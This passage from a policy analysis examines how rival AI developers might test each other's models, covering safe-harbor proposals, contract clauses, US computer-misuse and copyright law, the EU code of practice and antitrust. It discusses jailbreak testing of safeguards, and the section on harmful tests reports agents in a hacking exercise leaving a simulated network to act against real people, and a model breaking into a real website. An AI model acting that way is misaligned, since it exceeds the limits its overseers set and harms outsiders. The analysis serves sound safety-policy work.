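The table shows how two sets of terms apply to the rival's five acts from the discussion of the contracts. The middle column rests on the generous assumption that a developer has adopted the 2024 proposal and accepts the rival as a good-faith tester.

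| What the rival does | Under the 2024 proposal | Under the terms for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a benchmark score | Allowed for a safety test | Allowed for a safety test; other scores depend on the ordinary contract |
| Runs safety tests, leaving the safeguards alone, and reports the results to the owner | Allowed | Allowed, with notice and an appeal before a lasting loss of access |
| Compares the model with its own unreleased model and fixes the weaknesses it finds | Unclear: the waiver covers the research but perhaps not the fixes | Allowed for safety faults if no output goes into training |
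| Uses the model to grade its own model's answers during training | Forbidden in most cases, because this is product development | Forbidden |
| Tries to get past the safeguards to see what the model would do | Allowed if the tester follows the disclosure policy | Allowed for the registered team |

The proposal would make the most difference to comparisons with an unreleased model. Read broadly, the ordinary contracts forbid these comparisons or leave it unclear whether they are allowed. The new terms would allow them with all four companies' models, but only to look for safety faults. They would not help a rival that wanted to learn why Claude writes better code.

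The safe harbor would also clearly permit attacks on safeguards. OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI forbid these attacks in their ordinary terms, and Anthropic's policy leaves it unclear whether they are allowed. The filters would stay on, so a rival could test how well the protected model resists attack, but would need the owner's further agreement to learn what the model can do without them.

The new terms would remove doubts about whether OpenAI's publicity clause and SpaceXSI's confidentiality rule restrict publishing scores. Routine safety tests were already allowed, so a rival running them would gain only more secure access. Grading would stay forbidden, even when a developer wants the grades to make its own model more honest. A narrow exception for that purpose might do some good, but the owner of the grading model would find it very hard to tell such use from ordinary distillation.

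### What would have happened to Windsurf, OpenAI and Cursor

These terms would hardly have helped Windsurf, which needed a large supply of Claude to resell to programmers. If Windsurf had also run a registered safety team, that team could have kept a small account when Anthropic cut the main supply. But Anthropic could still have refused to sell Claude 4 through Windsurf's editor, and it would still have been short of computing capacity.

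OpenAI would have benefited most from the proposal. With separate accounts, Anthropic could have stopped OpenAI's programmers from using Claude Code without interrupting its safety researchers. Anthropic would have had to give those researchers notice and reasons for any suspension, and they would not have had to guess from a statement to WIRED whether the exception for safety evaluations applied to them. The permitted purpose would have covered OpenAI's comparisons of how Claude handled self-harm and defamation, but not its comparisons of coding and creative writing.

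The safe-harbor terms would not have prevented the dispute. Anthropic could still have made its complaint about Claude Code a few days before GPT-5 launched. OpenAI might have argued that its coding comparisons were partly safety tests, since a model that writes insecure code can do harm. The companies could at least have taken that argument to an independent reviewer.

Under the proposal, OpenAI could still have used the change-of-control clause to end its supply contract with Cursor after SpaceX bought Cursor. It gave Cursor 76 days' notice, far more than the five business days proposed here for testers. Programmers would still have had to wait for Astra. But SpaceX's own safety researchers could have tested OpenAI's released models from registered accounts while the companies negotiated. To close those accounts, OpenAI would have needed some evidence that the testers had broken the testing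 terms, and Musk's conduct at Twitter would not have been sufficient grounds.

Under equal terms, SpaceX would also have had to change its own contract. It could not have claimed a right to publish OpenAI's safety scores while treating performance information about Grok as confidential.

### Copying, cost and broken promises

A dishonest rival could use a testing account to collect training data. Impostors have already used Anthropic's security research programs, so a new exception for testers would probably attract some. Registration would stop strangers from using false names, but a rival's real safety team could still pass transcripts to colleagues for training.

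An agreed limit on exchanges, such as 200,000 per model, would reduce the damage. It would leave room for a large safety test and rule out copying on the scale that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax, though not on the smaller scale it attributed to DeepSeek. Since nobody can reliably tell testing from copying from the prompts, the model's owner would also need a right to an outside audit if it had specific evidence of a leak. A rival that refused such an audit should not expect the exemption.

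Malicious people might claim to be testers to get weapons instructions or attack computer systems. To deal with this, the 2024 proposal would have conduct judged afterward. Someone who breaks the law or ignores the disclosure rules gets no protection, and the developer's ordinary filters stay on. This is a good answer for rivals, whose staff are easy to identify, but less convincing for a large public program, where a company might have to judge thousands of strangers.

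The owner would also have to pay people to register testers, read reports and answer appeals. Researchers already complain that access programs are slow, and too few staff may be part of the reason. Longpre and colleagues would pass much of this work to universities and nonprofits. Agreements between rivals would be cheaper to run because there are only a few leading developers, but the results could do the model's owner more harm. Fable's 19 days offline show how much harm a test report can do, even if the owner thinks the fault is minor. Getting the evidence early would limit that harm but not remove it.

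Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. Twitter once offered researchers special API access and later shut the program down, and Anthropic can change its standard terms on 30 days' notice. Rivals would therefore do better with a signed agreement for a fixed period, which would let them finish any test they had started and repeat it on the next released model. But no private agreement could have kept a tester's access open when the government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers.

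The requirement for equal terms creates a similar weakness. If one company withdrew, the other would be tempted to do the same, which would stop both sets of safety tests during the kind of dispute the agreement was meant to survive. Requiring each company to let current tests finish, whatever the other had done, would help.

### When the test itself does harm

Tests can harm people who have nothing to do with either company. *Incident Report* (2026), published in August by Britain's AI Security Institute, described an exercise in which AI agents were supposed to break into a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents went beyond that network and acted against real people and organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no real-world harm.

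The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. Its monitoring was not designed to catch this behavior as it happened, and some of the tasks were set up incorrectly. OpenAI (2026) disclosed a separate incident the same day, in which the testing company Irregular accidentally connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet and an OpenAI model then broke into a real website. Meta disclosed a similar accident involving an independent testing company, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

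These incidents weaken the case for letting more people run dangerous tests, since even specialists with official permission lost control of theirs. They are much less relevant to ordinary safety tests, because asking a released model thousands of questions about medicine or discrimination gives it no opportunity to attack anyone. The danger rises when a tester gives an agent tools, internet access and a reason to hack something, especially if the model's owner has relaxed the safeguards.

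Terms for rivals should therefore require a written plan for tests of that kind. The plan would specify which systems the agent may access, who monitors it, and when the tester must stop. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on these points with outside testers. A source told Axios that the companies involved had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards beforehand, which left them with different expectations (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*).

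A tester that follows the plan and reports an accident immediately should keep its protection from the model's owner, or testers will have a reason to hide their mistakes. A tester that ignores the plan should lose that protection. The model's owner cannot waive the rights of an outsider whose website the agent damaged, so the two companies would also need to agree in advance on who pays for that damage.

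## What courts, copyright law and regulators say

A safe harbor protects testers only if the model's owner has adopted one. Other testers have to rely on general law, which determines whether the owner can enforce its contract, when testing could count as computer misuse, and whether the owner may refuse to supply a competitor. Courts have not yet applied much of this law to AI models, so the answers often depend on older software disputes.

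### Benchmark bans in older software

Bans on publishing benchmarks date from the 1980s. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a comparison of database programs in which Oracle's did badly. Oracle then forbade customers to publish benchmark results without its approval. Other database companies copied the restriction, and programmers still call it a "DeWitt clause". SpaceXSI's rule that "performance information" is confidential may have the same effect.

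The best-known American case on such bans involved Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software. It printed a notice on its disks and download page telling customers not to disclose benchmark results or publish reviews without its consent. In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion reviewed six firewall programs, including one from Network Associates, apparently after the company had refused permission. The program did badly, and the company protested, quoting the notice. New York's attorney general investigated and sued the company.

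The company lost in January 2003 on a narrow ground, according to the ruling reproduced in FindLaw's *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*. The notice called its bans "rules and regulations" and told customers to read the license agreement, which did not contain the bans and stated that it was the entire agreement. A customer who read both could therefore conclude that some outside authority had imposed the bans, which made the notice deceptive under New York law. The judge barred the company from using the notice and ordered it to inform the attorney general 30 days before imposing any new restriction on publishing tests or reviews.

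The ruling also called the notice unenforceable, but Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog, noted that the court did not explain why. Law Journal Newsletters' *e-Commerce Docket Sheet* (2003) says the notice was unenforceable because it was separate from the license. A developer can avoid that problem by putting the ban in the contract, as SpaceXSI did with its confidentiality rule. The decision came from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

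Software companies argued that they should approve reviews in advance because a reviewer who asked first would get the latest version and write a more accurate review, according to FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003). The same concern applies to AI models, which change every few weeks. But Network Associates showed that a veto was unnecessary when, for some products, it replaced its ban on unapproved reviews with a notice asking testers to check that they had the current version.

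Congress went further in the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids terms in standard contracts that stop an individual customer from publishing a review or performance assessment. The act might help a student who tests Grok on a personal account. It would do little for OpenAI, because it protects reviews by individuals and has an exception for confidential commercial information that SpaceXSI could try to use.

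Large cloud providers have adopted a milder rule. Amazon Web Services lets customers publish benchmarks of its services if they include enough information for others to repeat the test. In return, Amazon may benchmark the customer's products and publish the results, whatever the customer's own terms say. Google's and Microsoft's cloud terms have contained similar conditions. AI developers could easily copy this rule, which would stop a company from publishing its rivals' scores while keeping its own confidential. The rule covers only publication, though, so a rival could still breach a non-compete clause by using the scores to improve its model.

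### Whether a court would enforce a non-compete clause

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that many of the restrictions AI developers place on customers may be unenforceable, and that bans on competing are among the weakest. They reason that American copyright protects only work by human authors, so a model's replies generally have no copyright. Several developers also assign whatever rights exist to the customer. A developer that wants to stop a rival from training on those replies therefore has to rely mainly on its contract.

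Contract claims arise under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about which contract claims are equivalent. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a license that restricted the use of telephone listings, although nobody owned a copyright in them. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York rejected a lyrics website's contract claim alleging that Google had copied its transcriptions. The court held that copyright law overrode the claim because it was not different enough in kind from a copyright claim.

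This argument threatens OpenAI's clause more than Anthropic's. OpenAI forbids a use of its models' output, which resembles a restriction on copying, whereas Anthropic forbids using its service for a competitive purpose. Henderson and Lemley note that the law treats access to uncopyrightable information differently from copying it. Anthropic's clause, which restricts testers more, may therefore be more likely to survive a challenge based on copyright.

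Anthropic's clause is more vulnerable to a challenge on competition grounds. Henderson and Lemley think antitrust and related doctrines could invalidate terms that restrain competitors. California law, which normally governs both companies' standard contracts, is unusually strict about agreements that keep people out of a line of business. But in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the state's supreme court held that judges should weigh the effects of such restraints between businesses rather than void them automatically. Anthropic could argue that its clause leaves OpenAI free to build any chatbot without using Claude.

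Some of Henderson and Lemley's other points would not help a rival developer much. They doubt that terms posted on a website always form a contract, but a company that clicked "accept" and paid for an API account would struggle to deny agreeing to them. They also point out that the terms don't bind people who never agreed to them, so a competitor can collect replies that others have posted online. Those replies are useful for training a model but not for testing one, because testers need answers to their own questions.

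Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no developer had sued for damages or a court order to enforce such terms, and the cutoffs since then have not led to a ruling on the clauses. OpenAI said it respected Anthropic's decision in August 2025, and OpenAI and SpaceX negotiated a new agreement. The clauses can still deter people who don't want to be the test case. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of five AI providers and found particular difficulties for researchers in security and computational social science. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) considers voiding problematic terms and penalizing companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. A penalty would matter because developers currently risk little by including a clause that a court might later reject.

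A supplier can also close an account without going to court. A tester who loses access has to bring the case, and the contract may limit what they can win. Even a ruling that Anthropic's non-compete clause was void would not require the company to keep selling to OpenAI, because it can end the contract without giving a reason. Enforceability matters more when a supplier seeks damages, because a tester owes none for breaking a void clause.

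### When testing could count as computer misuse

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. It allows civil suits as well as prosecutions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the second ban narrowly, holding that a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

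A rival that tests Claude from its own paid account is therefore unlikely to violate this law, even if it breaches the non-compete clause. The law is less clear about jailbreaks. A tester who uses one to get a model to answer a forbidden question has arguably only misused the service, but a tester who uses one to get another customer's files from an AI agent has a much weaker defense.

The risk also rises after a cutoff. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures had broken the law by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. A banned tester that opened a new account under another name would be in a similar position.

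The Justice Department has told federal prosecutors since May 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. Its definition of good faith, which the 2024 safe-harbor proposal adopted, covers testing for a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. That better describes trying to make an AI agent leak passwords than studying whether a model flatters its users. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so the model's owner could still sue.

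### The copyright exemption that AI researchers sought

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical barriers that control access to copyrighted works. It can apply even if someone does nothing unlawful with the work. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions, on the advice of the Copyright Office. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research.

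In the triennial rulemaking that ended in October 2024, supporters of AI research asked for an exemption for "trustworthiness" research, which would have covered tests for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, supported allowing such research. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption, and it was denied, as IPWatchdog reported in *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

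Perlmutter accepted that trustworthy AI was important but thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. Perlmutter wrote that the researchers' problems "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. For example, a copyright exemption would not stop Anthropic from suspending an account.

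The refusal had an advantage for testers. If section 1201 was not the source of their problems, a developer would have more trouble using it against someone who only sends a model difficult prompts. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy still warned in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* that other methods might be risky. For instance, someone who broke encryption to study an AI system for bias would probably fall outside the exemption for security research.

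The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* groups requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes but does not specify whether any of them covers AI research. Supporters have until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. The Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, which it will reconsider. The security exemption should therefore continue. Renewed exemptions will take effect in October 2027, and a new one for AI testers would probably start then too.

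### What the European code promises evaluators

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes much further than American law. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The independent experts who led the drafting of that chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 developers of the most advanced models.

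The final text of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent outside evaluators free access to models already on the market. The table compares this access with an ordinary paid account.

| | Ordinary customer | Evaluator chosen under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable released version | At the listed price, if on general sale | Free |
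| The model's written reasoning | Often hidden or summarized | Included, if available |
| Version with the fewest safeguards | No | Yes |
| Use of test questions to train the model | Depends on the contract | Only with the evaluator's permission |
| Lawsuit or suspension because of the testing | Possible | Forbidden if the evaluator meets five conditions |
| Publication | Depends on the contract | The developer can normally delay it by no more than 30 business days |

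The promise against "legal or technical retaliation" resembles the 2024 proposal for legal and technical safe harbors. To keep this protection, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model's availability, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing faults.

None of the five conditions concerns competition, and the definition of an independent evaluator does not exclude rivals. An evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and be free from its control. OpenAI could plausibly qualify as an independent evaluator of Claude. SpaceX would have more difficulty because it sells computing capacity to Anthropic and so has a financial reason to stay on good terms with it.

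But the code gives no particular evaluator a right to access. Developers publish their own criteria for choosing among applicants and need to accept only an adequate number, so Anthropic could accept only universities and nonprofits. It could also defend rejecting a competitor, because the code lets developers access and analyze evaluators' results only to assess and reduce serious risks from the model. If a competitor had the version of Claude with the fewest safeguards, Anthropic could not freely search the transcripts for signs of copying.

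The promise against retaliation also seems to protect only evaluators chosen under the code, so a rival that tested Claude from an ordinary account would probably have to rely on the contract. Even a chosen evaluator could not invoke the promise if it trained a competing model on Claude's replies, because Anthropic would then be acting against the training and not against "testing and/or publication".

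The code also requires outside testing before release, unless a model is about as safe as one that has already passed assessment or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search. Evaluators need experience in the relevant risk, good information security, and an agreement to protect confidential information. The developer must not store or analyze the evaluators' test questions and the model's replies without permission. A rival's safety team could meet these requirements, but a developer would be very reluctant to show a competitor its next model.

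The code focuses on risks of large-scale harm and names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for others, but someone studying sexist hiring advice could not be sure of getting access.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026, a date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Its powers include demanding information or access to models and ordering recalls. An evaluator that suffered retaliation could complain to the Commission but would have no contract under which to sue. Developers may also comply with the Act without following the code, so a company that disliked the code's promises to evaluators could leave it and defend a different approach.

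### Refusing to supply a rival

American courts generally let a company choose its customers, even if it has a monopoly. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the dominant ski company in Aspen withdrew from a profitable joint ticket with its only local competitor and refused to sell that competitor tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, but in 2004 it described the case as near the outer limit of antitrust liability.

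Windsurf's case resembles *Aspen Skiing* in one respect, because Windsurf offered to pay for all its capacity and Anthropic still cut it off. But Anthropic had several strong competitors and gave an ordinary business reason for the cutoff, a shortage of computing power. OpenAI would have an even weaker case, since it sells a competing model and Anthropic accused it of breaking the contract.

American judges usually define a market by what customers could buy instead, and rarely treat one company's product as a market of its own. A tester might correctly argue that Claude has no substitute, because testing Gemini can't show whether Claude lies, but this is unlikely to persuade a court. The tester would also have to show harm to competition, not just a loss of safety information.

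European law is somewhat more favorable to the customer. Hetzscholdt describes a case in which Meta changed the terms of access to WhatsApp's business interface, and the European Commission issued an interim order telling it to restore access for other companies' general-purpose AI assistants on the earlier terms. The order is a useful precedent for acting quickly, because a company that waits years for a final ruling will have missed many generations of models.

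The order is weaker support for a right to test. The Commission was protecting the ability of AI assistants to compete. Meta controls access to people on WhatsApp, which a competing assistant needs and cannot recreate, but a safety tester isn't trying to reach Claude's customers.

In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, which runs apps on car screens, the European Union's highest court made it easier to challenge some refusals of access to a platform. If a dominant company built a platform for others to use, its refusal to admit an app can be illegal even if the app could survive without the platform. An AI developer's API is also built for others to use, but a rival would first have to prove that the developer was dominant. The court also allowed refusals that protect a platform's security, a reason AI developers could easily give.

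A commercial partnership may get a company better access than competition law would. According to Hetzscholdt, the US Federal Trade Commission found that partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers had given the cloud providers sensitive technical and business information unavailable to others. Amazon, for example, was already selling Claude when it tested Fable 5. A startup could not get access to test Claude that way.

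### Agreements between rivals

Competition law can also discourage rivals from cooperating. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The claim is unproven, but it gives company lawyers a reason to be careful about anything the four competitors do together.

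An agreement to test each other's models should be much easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, because it gives customers more information about the companies' products rather than restricting what the companies sell. American courts would probably weigh the benefits of a testing agreement against any harm to competition. The 2025 exchange carried little risk because both companies tested released models and published their findings.

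The risk would rise if the companies tested unreleased models, because each would learn what the other was about to sell. They could reduce that risk by having an outside body run the rival's tests and pass back only the safety findings. A promise to delay a model whenever the other company found a fault would be riskier, since a court might see it as giving a competitor control over a product launch.

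Developers may share technical signs of fraud and then decide separately whom to ban. If they agreed to refuse service to the same suspected copiers, they could face a claim of illegal boycott, and a tester banned by mistake would have a strong reason to bring it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. The 2025 exchange supports Altman's view, at least for tests of released models. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

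Guidance seems a sensible answer for testing because it could specify which kinds of information rivals may exchange, while an exemption broad enough to cover every safety discussion could also shelter agreements about release dates. The companies could also use an existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Competitors that notify the government of a qualifying joint research project are generally liable only for the actual damage it causes, not the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim. A mutual testing program might qualify if it were set up as joint research.

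### American proposals for outside testing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let the industry's leaders shape regulation in their own favor.

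The waiting period could help outside testers, who often get a week or two with a new model. Two or three months would leave time to design new tests and investigate strange results before the model helped build a more capable one. A rival could use that time only if the model was already on sale or the developer gave the rival access.

Anthropic had also been circulating a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on October 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording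 "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

Without licensing, a rival's safety team would not need official approval to act as an evaluator. That could also help new testing organizations, but it would make it easier for a developer to hire a lenient evaluator. A license might exclude weak evaluators, but also competitors if it required commercial independence from the whole industry.

Neither proposal, as reported, would give rivals the right to test a developer's models. A developer could meet an outside testing requirement without using a competitor as the tester, and both proposals concern the oversight of powerful models rather than the terms of ordinary API contracts. If Congress wanted rivals to test one another's models, it could add a short provision barring developers from enforcing non-compete clauses against good-faith safety testing of released models, or closing accounts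 because of it. Developers could still forbid training on the models' replies.
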